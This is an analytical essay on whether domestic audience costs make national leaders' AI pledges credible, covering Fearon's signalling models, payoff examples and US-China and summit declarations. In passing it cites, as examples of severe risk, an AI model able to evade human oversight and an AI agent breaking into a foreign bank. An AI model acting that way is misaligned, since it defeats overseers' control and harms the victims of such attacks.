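# Audience costs and the credibility of national leaders' AI pledges

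## Public promises and the price of breaking them

In international relations, an audience cost is the political penalty a leader faces at home for breaking a public commitment to another country. The penalty may be a drop in approval, trouble with the legislature or a lost election. Political scientists developed the idea, mainly in studying threats of war, to explain how governments that distrust one another can still believe some of what they tell one another. Writers on AI policy have recently borrowed it. Heads of government now make public statements and sign declarations about what their countries will and will not do with AI, and other governments have to decide how far to trust these pledges.

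### Hidden intentions

A government can count a rival's warships far more easily than it can learn what the rival intends to do with them. When the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy was mainly uncertain about how far the Soviet Union would go, and less so about the missiles themselves, according to military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*. Asking a rival about its intentions helps little because, as Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, nobody can credibly reveal private information when others know she has a reason to bluff.

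Suppose a president promises that no AI system in her country will ever have the authority to launch a nuclear weapon. A government that intends to keep this promise would make it, but so would one that is already building such a system, because a reassured rival is less likely to build its own. The rival hears the same words either way, so it can't tell from them which kind of government it faces. Game theorists call a promise like this, which a leader can make and break without penalty, cheap talk.

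AI probably makes governments' intentions harder to read than they were in 1962. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents) make civilian technology easier to convert to military use, so other states learn less about a government's purposes from watching it develop such a model. A data centre has many plausible uses, whereas a missile site in Cuba had only one.

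### Fearon's answer

A promise would be more credible if it were easy for an honest government to make but hard for a dishonest one. In the 1950s the United States had taken on security commitments around the world and needed others to believe that it would fight for them. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling used the new field of game theory to argue that a state could make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands.

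In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs a political cost at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who would never fight over the issue therefore has good reason to back down early, while that cost is still low. Because of this, each side can learn about the other's real preferences from its willingness to keep escalating in public, including whether it would rather settle or fight.

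Surprisingly, once the crisis in the model has begun, the military strength and interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect on who backs down. The outcome depends on relative audience costs, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon took this to suggest that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies.

Kennedy's televised speech of 22 October 1962, in which he announced a naval blockade of Cuba, illustrates how a public threat can be more credible than a private one. Had he sent the same warning to Moscow in a private letter, he could have let the Soviet ships through a week later, and few Americans would have known that he had threatened to stop them. By telling the whole country, he gave voters, Congress and the newspapers a standard to hold him to. A president who was not ready to stop the ships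 would have had a strong reason to avoid giving that speech, so giving it was evidence of his intentions that a letter would not have provided. Historians dispute how much this reasoning influenced either side in 1962, but the logic is clear enough, and it assumes only that Kennedy disliked losing support, not that he was honest.

### What has to happen for the mechanism to work

Audience costs make a pledge more believable only if several conditions are all met. One is that the leader must make the pledge where the domestic audience can hear it. Private assurances between diplomats do not meet this condition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI, treats such assurances as a standard case of cheap talk.

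The audience then has to notice the breach, meaning conduct that an informed observer would call a failure to keep the pledge. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) complained that most studies assume audience costs without explaining how they arise. In his account, citizens punish a leader for a policy they would reject if they knew as much about it as the leader does, so they need a source of information the leader does not control. Outsiders can easily follow a blockade because they can see whether ships get through. But if a president quietly gives an AI system a role in a classified command network, voters might not hear of it for years.

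People must mind a broken promise as well as notice it, and scholars disagree about why they would mind. In Fearon's phrase, a leader who makes a public threat "engages the national honor", and backing down damages the country's reputation. Others doubt that voters think much about reputation. Research described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* found that domestic audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent, and that earlier work had overestimated audience costs. If voters mainly judge competence, a leader who breaks an AI pledge and appears to gain by it may face very little punishment from them.

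An audience cost is the extra support a government loses for dropping a policy because it had promised to carry it out. Suppose voters want the government to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and the government promises other countries that it will, then drops the tests. Its support falls, but some of that fall would have happened without any promise, because voters wanted the tests anyway. Only the extra loss from having promised makes the promise more informative than silence.

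Disapproval has to cost the leader something, too. An unpopular decision may fade before the next election, or the leader may not face one.

Finally, the rival has to expect the penalty. A penalty that Beijing or Washington does not foresee may still restrain the leader who would face it, but it cannot make the pledge more believable abroad. If, for illustration, each of the four domestic steps holds four times in five, independently of the others, a leader who breaks a pledge is punished only about 41 per cent of the time, and a rival who reasons well will discount the penalty accordingly. When the mechanism does work, the leader keeps the pledge and nobody observes a penalty, which is one reason researchers have relied so heavily on survey experiments.

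### Four kinds of costly signal

Audience costs are one of several ways to make insincere statements costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands, where a leader incurs a cost only by failing to follow through, from sinking costs, where the leader incurs the cost at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. Quek noticed that this distinction combines two properties of a signal, whether its cost falls now or later and whether that cost depends on what the signaller goes on to do. Together, these properties give four kinds of signal, of which Fearon had named only two.

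Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. A signaller pays an installment cost in the future whatever happens. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the years of upkeep are installment costs. A signaller pays a reducible cost at once but can recover some of it by keeping its word. If a government builds bomb shelters and war comes, the lives saved recover some of what it spent, which lowers the cost of carrying out its threat to fight.

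Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the scheme to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They gave examples of each kind.

| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a breach triggers it | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
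| Sunk cost | At once | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, keeping one's word offsets it | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

The last example could mean that a government that has promised to field only systems its officers understand pays for the research up front, and recovers some of the money through fewer failures if it keeps the promise.

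CSET defines costly signals in general as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. This fits tying hands well but sunk costs badly, because the sender bears a sunk cost either way. Quek stresses that most real signals mix the categories. Kennedy's blockade exposed him to audience costs, but it also committed the navy to a long and risky operation. In the same speech, he announced that he was evacuating the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, a reducible cost that would make war less terrible if it came. Timing also matters. By Quek's reasoning, a government that announces a national testing centre for AI incurs no sunk cost until it starts to build.

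Quek also tested how large a cost has to be before it makes a threat more credible. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read a story in which Country X threatens Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each respondent read about one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one, while a high-cost signal was much more credible. Only reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. The respondents were members of the public judging an invented threat, and they knew the exact cost, which a real rival has to guess. Still, if governments reason at all similarly, a small audience cost may not make a leader any more credible than no cost would.

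### Threats and assurances

Fearon's theory grew out of military crises and centers on leaders who threaten force and then back out. Most AI pledges are instead promises of restraint, such as keeping AI away from some decision, or of cooperation, such as sharing the results of safety tests. Political scientists call a promise of restraint an assurance. A leader who breaks one "backs in", meaning she does what she said she would not do.

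The mechanism may work less well for assurances than for threats. Fearon's 1997 article refers to a "threat or commitment", and Schelling had already pointed out that threats contain assurances: "stop or I'll shoot" persuades nobody who expects to be shot anyway. But Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives reasons to think that assurances are systematically harder to make credible. A state issuing a threat wants to look more determined than it is, while a state offering reassurance wants to look more harmless. Looking harmless is most useful to a state that is gaining power and has hostile plans, because cooperative behaviour keeps its rivals from acting while they still can. Growing power therefore makes a state's promises of restraint less believable, even though it makes its threats more believable because the state will be readier to fight later.

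The domestic audience is also less dependable. Yoder argues that publics tend to value a reputation for toughness and are more likely to punish concessions than displays of strength. A leader who breaks a promise to a rival might therefore win approval at home. Experimental results on this point are mixed, and some early evidence of audience costs for breaking assurances has failed to replicate.

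Fearon, in a passage that Yoder quotes, doubted that leaders could tie their hands far into the future, because leaders and circumstances change. The Cuban missile crisis lasted about two weeks, and the president who had made the threat was still in office when it ended. An AI pledge may have to survive several changes of government, and a successor who breaks it can truthfully say that someone else made it.

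### How large a penalty would be enough

Patell and Guest consider probably the hardest case. They ask whether the United States, before gaining an AI lead great enough to threaten the survival of other states, could credibly promise not to use it that way. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed what even an aggressive American government expected to gain by doing so. Otherwise such a government would make the promise, wait until it had the lead, and break it. They conclude that the necessary penalty may be much larger than typical audience costs, and doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

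They do not think the penalty would be zero. They also note that a rival who is unsure whether such a lead is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, needs less persuading than one who is certain of both. Breaking most AI pledges would also bring a much smaller gain. A government that skips a promised round of model testing might save some money and a few months, and a modest loss of support could be enough to deter it. The penalty therefore matters only in relation to the gain from a breach. For the pledges that leaders actually make about AI, is the penalty at home larger than that gain, and can a rival government see that it is?

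## When a domestic penalty makes a promise believable

Whether the penalty at home outweighs the gain from breaking a promise depends on four quantities. Let *g* be what a leader gains by doing the thing she promised not to do. Let *a* be the penalty she suffers at home if the audience sees her do it, counting only the extra loss that comes from having promised. Let *p* be the chance that the audience sees it. Let *b* be what she gains if the rival believes her pledge, for instance because the rival then slows its weapons programme. The quantities *g*, *a* and *b* are all measured in the same unit, the political worth of an outcome to the leader.

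The leader can do three things. If she pledges and keeps her word, she gets *b*. If she makes no pledge and does as she likes, she gets *g*. If she pledges and then breaks the pledge, she gets *b* + *g* − *p·a*, since the rival's trust has already paid off by the time anyone learns of the breach. (She could also stay silent and hold back anyway, but that earns her nothing, and a pledge costs nothing to make.)

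A leader who has pledged keeps her word if *p·a* is at least *g*, whatever she intended when she made the pledge. If *p·a* is less than *g*, she will break any pledge she makes. She gains *g* whether or not she pledges, but pledging also brings her *b* and an expected penalty of *p·a*, so she stays silent if *p·a* exceeds *b*. In that case the pledge screens out insincere leaders, and a rival who hears it has good reason to believe it.

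The term *g* drops out of this second comparison, which is a little surprising. Whether an insincere leader lies depends only on what the lie itself would bring her and what she would risk by telling it, not on how much she wants the forbidden thing.

### Two leaders, three pledges

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 3, *a* is 8 and *p* is 0.5, so the expected penalty is 4. One leader would gain 2 from a breach and another would gain 10. The table shows what each leader gets from each course of action, first with these numbers, then with a vaguer pledge, and then with a pledge that is worth more if the rival believes it.

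| Pledge | Gain from a breach | Pledge and keep | Act without pledging | Pledge and break | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (*b* = 3, *p* = 0.5) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Pledge and keep |
| Clear (*b* = 3, *p* = 0.5) | 10 | 3 | 10 | 9 | Act without pledging |
| Vague (*b* = 3, *p* = 0.1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.2 | Pledge and break |
| Vague (*b* = 3, *p* = 0.1) | 10 | 3 | 10 | 12.2 | Pledge and break |
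| More valuable (*b* = 6, *p* = 0.5) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Pledge and keep |
| More valuable (*b* = 6, *p* = 0.5) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 | Pledge and break |

When the pledge is clear, only the leader who will keep it makes it, so the rival learns which leader it faces. Vague wording, which is common in AI declarations, prevents this. If it is unclear what counts as a breach, the audience will seldom recognise one. At a *p* of 0.1, the expected penalty is only 0.8, so both leaders pledge and then break their word. Without clearer wording, the penalty would have to exceed 30, rather than 6, to stop the insincere leader from pledging.

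The last two rows are less intuitive because the penalty has not changed. Trust has become more valuable, so the second leader now finds it worth accepting the penalty to gain it. Since both leaders make the pledge, the rival learns nothing from hearing it, even though the first leader keeps hers.

A rival who understood this would discount the pledge, which would make it less valuable. Suppose the rival initially thinks the two leaders are equally likely, and *b* shrinks in proportion to its trust. In equilibrium, the second leader pledges only half the time. Two-thirds of pledges are then sincere, trust is worth 4 rather than 6, and the second leader gets 10 whether she lies or not. So a penalty too small to deter every insincere leader may still deter some, and the rival should then partly believe the pledge.

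These thresholds may help explain why only a high tied-hands cost made a threat more credible in Quek's experiment. If a leader stands to gain 3 by lying, raising the expected penalty from 0 to 2 does not change her decision, but raising it from 2 to 4 does.

### Bluffing and the size of the penalty

Fearon's 1997 article on tying hands and sinking costs reached a stronger result for signals of resolve, which is that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal in equilibrium (where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan). This corresponds to the clear pledge in the table. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, since those who keep their word face no penalty, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. The result about bluffing puzzled him because real leaders do sometimes seem to bluff.

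One possible answer is that the penalties available to them are too small. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who threatens to fight for something that a challenger wants. A large audience cost can make the threat credible in either of two ways. It can make backing down so painful that even an irresolute defender would fight, or it can keep such a defender from issuing the threat. These are the binding and screening conditions applied to deterrence.

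Making a leader carry out a threat can require quite a different penalty from stopping her from bluffing. In one case that Sawada and colleagues plot, the irresolute defender values the prize at 0.8 and would end up 1.02 worse off by fighting for it than by giving it up, so it takes a penalty of 1.02 to make her fight. But if a firm threat deters two challengers in five, a penalty of about 0.53 stops her from bluffing. If she bluffed, she would gain 0.8 two times in five and lose 0.53 the other three, which averages out to about zero. With a smaller penalty, irresolute defenders bluff at least some of the time.

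In the model, a penalty that binds an irresolute defender makes war more likely, because she now fights challengers to whom she would otherwise have given way. This result does not carry over to promises of restraint, because a leader bound by such a promise has to hold back rather than fight. That could leave her country exposed if the rival cheats, but she is less likely to go to war just to keep her word.

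If honest leaders never incur the penalty, they have no obvious reason to keep it small. Yoder reports that Fearon inferred from this that a limited signal of resolve actually conveys weakness, because a resolved leader would have sent the strongest one available. A rival might reason the same way about an AI pledge that a government could easily have worded more precisely, but vagueness seems to be only weak evidence of bad faith. Reiter's main thesis is that states avoid tying their hands because they want to stay free to keep out of the wrong war. An honest government might want some room in an AI pledge for similar reasons, for example in case its rival defects first.

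### Why frightened rivals are harder to reassure

Yoder points out that a state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival would otherwise harm it, for instance by building up its own forces or trying to hold back the state's growth. The harm that the state avoids by reassuring the rival is *b*. According to *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), threats are useful in a wide range of negotiations, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them, for instance because power is shifting. Leaders therefore tend to need assurances when *b* is large, but a large *b* also tempts insincere leaders to offer them.

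*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* covers the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 in its discussion of false assurances. The crisis looks much like the last row of the table. Hitler told Britain and France that he wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. Because they believed him, Germany avoided a war that autumn, and no voter or legislature could punish him when he occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March.

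A promise of restraint towards one rival often restricts what a country can do about others, so keeping it can be a disadvantage even for a government that means the rival no harm. If the United States promised China that it would keep AI out of some class of weapons, it could not use AI in those weapons against Russia either. In the model, this makes *g* larger for a peaceful leader. With the first set of numbers, a leader whose *g* is 3.5 would keep the pledge if she made it, but she does better by saying nothing (3.5 against 3). The rival could easily mistake her silence for hostility.

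### The promise not to exploit a decisive lead

*g* is probably largest for the promise that Patell and Guest study, which is not to "trample" other countries by using a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. Such an advantage would let the United States prevail in every form of power and stay in that position indefinitely.

Their appendix models this as a game like Fearon's, except that the state is trying to show restraint instead of resolve. The American government is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by trampling, or aggressive, in which case it would gain *V*. Only the government knows which it is. It makes a promise and attaches a penalty, *m*, to breaking it. The rival then either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*, or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gets its advantage and decides whether to trample. If it tramples, the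 rival loses *L*, which is more than *c*. If it holds back, both sides get zero.

At the last step, an aggressive government gets *V* − *m* by trampling and zero by holding back, so it holds back if *m* is at least *V*. A rival who sees that the penalty is this large has no reason to attack. Both kinds of government will make the promise because it saves them from a war. Tying hands therefore works in this game, but only because the penalty restrains the aggressive government.

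Patell and Guest prove that the penalty doesn't work by screening, because with these payoffs there is no equilibrium in which only restrained governments make the promise. In such an equilibrium, the rival would trust any government that promised, so an aggressive government could promise, avoid the war and decide later whether to keep its word. At worst it would get zero, which is better than −*c*. Screening was possible in the simpler model because a leader who said nothing could still take *g*. Here, saying nothing leads to war, so no government wants to stay silent.

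They find one exception. An aggressive government might be so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use. A penalty of at least *V* + *c* would deter such a government from promising. Suppose, again for illustration, that *V* is 100 and *c* is 20. A penalty of 100 is enough to bind a government to its promise, but deterring an aggressive government from making the promise takes a penalty of 120 and works only if that government is unusually afraid of losing its lead.

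Sunk costs are an even worse signal of restraint. With the same numbers, a restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 120, because avoiding the war also gives it a chance at the prize. An expense large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore be far more than the restrained one would accept. Threats work the other way, because the state that is willing to fight usually values the disputed thing more and so will spend more to convince others that it will fight. Mobilising troops can therefore show resolve, whereas heavy spending on AI safety would not by itself show that a government will leave its rivals alone.

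#### How large is the prize?

Nobody knows what *V* is, and Patell and Guest think a rival might take it to be enormous. They call this the power-shift problem. The penalty has to restrain the government that exists after the advantage arrives, which may be in a very different position from the one that made the promise. A sum that looks huge today could seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Other states normally punish a promise-breaker by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation, in which case part of the penalty would disappear as the gain from a breach grew.

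Fearon himself doubts that the prize is so large. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even superhuman AI is unlikely to end a country's vulnerability to nuclear attack. Destroying a well-protected arsenal in a single strike would require an enormous number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic way to test the plan beforehand. A country facing a much better missile defence could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. As long as it could still destroy some of the attacker's cities, invading it would be dangerous, however good the attacker's drones were.

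If Fearon is right, ordinary penalties count for more than the power-shift problem suggests, but the rival has to agree with him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, rightly or wrongly. A rival who greatly overestimates *V* will disbelieve an American promise as firmly as if the estimate were accurate.

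#### Who will be in office?

A second difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change after it makes the promise. This can happen even without an election, because those already in office may want more as dominance comes within reach. Suppose a restrained government has some chance of turning aggressive before it gains the advantage. The rival will wait only if that chance is no greater than *c*/*L*, its loss from a war divided by its loss if an aggressive government gains the advantage. If these are 20 and 100, the rival can tolerate a one-in-five chance. It might well think a single American presidential election carries more risk than that.

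The calculation assumes that the penalty would not stop a government that had turned aggressive. If *m* were larger than *V*, a new government would also have to keep the promise, and the rival would not need to care who was in office. The type shift is a problem because the penalty may be smaller than *V*, especially for a successor who can disown the promise.

#### Would voters punish the breach?

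In the model, the penalty is fixed in advance, but voters decide how large it is once they know what the breach has brought them. If Patell and Guest's doubts about American voters are justified, voters object least when the country gains most, so *a* falls as *g* rises. They would have less reason to be lenient if the gain went only to the leader or to a favoured company.

In theory, however, citizens can have reason to punish a leader even if they do not value consistency for its own sake. In the model of *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost*, the best strategy for such citizens is always to punish leaders who start a crisis and then back down. But this result is about leaders who retreat, and it isn't clear that voters would have the same reason to punish a leader whose broken promise paid off.

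Patell and Guest still expect that the United States would lose something by trampling its rivals, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have stayed prosperous and respected by out-innovating everyone else. They think this loss is probably too small to make the promise credible on its own.

Congress could make the penalty larger and more certain by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. Members would then have an occasion to object, and a president who ignored them would be more likely to face the penalty. The rules on covert action also matter, because they let the president limit notice to eight congressional leaders in "extraordinary circumstances." Patell and Guest suggest tightening these rules and warn that any such law needs careful drafting. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that did not pass, covered combat operations that involve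 members of the armed forces and last, or seem likely to last, more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike with AI-derived weapons, which could be shorter and involve no members of the armed forces.

#### What if the rival is unsure?

The rival's uncertainty probably helps more than any of this. To expect trampling, the rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it in this way. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The overall risk is then 12.5 per cent. With the costs above, the rival goes to war only if the risk exceeds 20 per cent, so it would wait even without a promise from the United States.

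At 70 per cent for each, the overall risk is 34 per cent and the rival would attack. To prevent the attack, an American promise would only have to lower the rival's estimate of American aggressiveness from 70 per cent to about 40. A promise backed by a modest penalty might conceivably do that, especially alongside other measures, although it could never reassure a rival who was certain of all three.

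### Smaller promises

*g* is far smaller for a promise to tell other governments about serious AI accidents. A government that hides an accident avoids some embarrassment and perhaps protects a military or commercial secret. The benefits of making the promise are also modest. Other governments may share their own reports in return, but no government is refraining from war because of these reports, so an insincere government has little to gain by joining in.

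Suppose that *g* is 1 and *b* is 2, on a scale where exploiting a decisive lead is worth 100. If the public has a 30% chance of finding out about a concealed accident, a penalty of about 3.3 is enough to bind the leader. A penalty above 6.7 would also deter any leader who did not intend to comply from making the promise. Binding a leader to a promise not to exploit a decisive lead would take a penalty of at least 100, even if the public were certain to see the breach.

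However, the penalty for breaking a modest promise may also be very small. The whole world would notice if the United States trampled another country, but few voters would notice that a report was never filed, and those who did might not care much. The gain from silence also varies greatly between accidents. The accidents a rival would most want to hear about, such as a military system nearly firing without orders, are also the ones a government would have most reason to hide. If hiding such an accident is worth 5 instead of 1, the penalty needed to bind the leader rises from 3.3 to almost 17. A government could therefore report minor accidents faithfully for years and still conceal the first serious one.

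## What leaders have promised about AI and whether a breach would be noticed

In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. This agreement between Xi and Donald Trump was close to a promise to report AI accidents. Heads of government and their ministers had made several other public pledges about AI since November 2023. The table lists the main pledges, what each speaker promised to do, and what an ordinary citizen could see if it didn't happen.

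| Pledge | Who spoke | Conduct promised | By when | What a citizen could see if it were broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Keep talking and meet again; encourage developers to be open about safety | Next meeting in 2024 | No meeting |
| Seoul statements, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Support AI safety institutes (leaders); develop proposals on risk thresholds (ministers) | Before the next summit, in France (thresholds only) | No published thresholds |
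| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Both presidents | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No date | Almost nothing |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 governments, without the US and UK | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe | No date | Very little |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Governments at the summit | Voluntary cooperation on spreading the benefits of AI | No date | Very little |
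| Trump-Xi understanding, May 2026 | Both presidents | "Guardrails" on AI | No date | Very little |
| Trump-Xi agreement, September 2026 | Both governments | A dialogue on AI, and a channel for incidents | Next exchange "by" or "in" November 2026; no date for the channel | No announced exchange; an unreported incident could stay secret |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Trump and AI companies | Safety teams and outside auditors at the companies | 31 December 2026 | A company that names no auditor |

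### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments each published an account of the September agreement. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its account a day later. The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents.

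The Americans wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese wrote "in November 2026". On a strict reading, the American deadline expired on 31 October and the Chinese one on 30 November. The White House also described the dialogue as already established, whereas the State Council described an agreement to establish it.

The American and Chinese accounts differed even on the name of the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account called it AI, and so did the state news agency Xinhua's bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). If this was a promise, it was trivial and seems to have lasted less than a day. But such discrepancies make a breach hard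 to establish, because each government can hold itself to its own version.

The date was still the easiest part of the agreement to check. Berkowitz (2026) relayed the American version the next morning in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

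Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. The article mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

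In November, the two presidents exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI. An official could cite that conversation to claim that the promise of a dialogue had been kept. A critic could answer that a dialogue means a meeting of specialists with an agenda. Neither government had defined "dialogue", so voters have no way to decide who is right.

The channel is harder still to judge because it has no date. As Bessent described it, the channel should let each government alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models is involved in a serious incident. But neither government has explained in public who would run it or what an alert would lead to, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be, so a government that kept quiet about an AI agent breaking into a foreign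 bank could say that it had not considered the incident serious.

Even if the governments settled all this, the public would have to learn two things to see a breach: that an accident had happened and that nobody had warned the other side. In the earlier example of a hidden accident, the public had a 30 per cent chance of finding out. If it learns about the missing warning in only half of those cases, the chance of seeing a breach falls to 15 per cent and the penalty needed to deter one doubles.

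The rival can notice a breach more easily than voters can, because it knows whether it received a warning. If an American accident became public, Beijing could announce that Washington had said nothing. But many Americans would probably not believe Beijing, and the White House could hardly prove otherwise without publishing its confidential messages.

Private companies run the most capable American models, so the US government can tell China only about incidents that the companies report or that it discovers itself. A president could fail to warn China about an incident without knowing it had happened, and voters might reasonably blame the company.

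The understanding on AI "guardrails" that Trump and Xi reached in Beijing in May contained even less that either leader could break. In September, when Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, so it is hard to call this a breach. By stating his reluctance openly, Trump also gave voters less reason to expect guardrails, so he would have less to answer for if none followed.

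### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This may be the most important of the leaders' statements about AI. Both governments published it, and a rival would care a great deal whether the other side meant it.

The presidents affirmed a need, though, without saying what either country would do or refrain from doing. Their statement is also narrow in scope. A government could let an AI system detect incoming missiles, estimate how reliable the warning was and rank the possible responses, then give a president four minutes to approve the top-ranked one. Many people would doubt that a human had been in control, even though the president made the decision.

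The Biden administration had used more demanding wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which said that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers at least some of the warning and analysis that come before the decision. The joint statement with Xi covers only the decision itself. The narrower wording may have been necessary to get China to agree to any statement, since Beijing had been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with Washington at all.

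Voters could not see a breach of the Lima statement, because an automated nuclear command system would look the same from outside as one with an officer at every step. The statement also has no end date, and Biden left office nine weeks after making it, so it could be broken under any later president.

### The summit declarations

Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. Its central paragraph is mostly about what others should do. The signatories affirm that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they "encourage" these developers to be transparent about their plans for measuring and reducing dangers.

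A government that has promised to encourage transparency can hardly break that promise. Even if every AI company stopped publishing safety information, the signatories could say that they had encouraged it and been ignored. *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2023) reports only one clear commitment with a date, which was to continue the dialogue and meet again in 2024. The signatories kept it by meeting in Seoul that May.

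Leaders and ministers issued separate texts at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). In their declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU "support" efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, "strive to promote" cooperation on research and "call for" more international cooperation. In the annexed *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they affirm that coordination is important. These verbs commit leaders to little. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name, and it is hard to find a sentence in the declaration that this contradicted.

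The ministers went further a day later in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued in the name of 27 countries and the EU. It dealt with the point at which an AI model becomes too dangerous to release without special precautions. FE News' *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which reprints the British announcement, gives as possible examples a model that helps someone make or use chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight.

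The ministers aimed to have proposals on these thresholds ready for discussion before governments met at the next summit, in France. In the headline summary of its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described this as "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks". Further down, it wrote that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. A citizen who heard the announcement would have expected thresholds, but a minister could fulfil the actual undertaking by circulating a discussion paper.

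At France's summit in Paris in February 2025, governments still did not agree on shared thresholds. Participants issued a general statement about making AI inclusive and sustainable. Much of the work on thresholds had meanwhile passed to the companies. In Seoul, a group of leading developers had promised to publish their own safety frameworks before the French summit, including the risks they would consider intolerable. Several did so, each setting its own limits.

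Anyone could have discovered this by comparing two public documents issued nine months apart, but I doubt many voters did. Most of the politicians responsible had also left office. Rishi Sunak, whose government co-hosted the Seoul summit, lost office in July 2024, and Biden left the following January. Ministers had made the more specific promise, so it would have been hard to catch a head of government contradicting himself.

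China sent officials to the ministerial session in Seoul but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024). It had signed the looser text at Bletchley six months earlier, so the group may have lost its most important member because the Seoul wording was more specific. In Paris, China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

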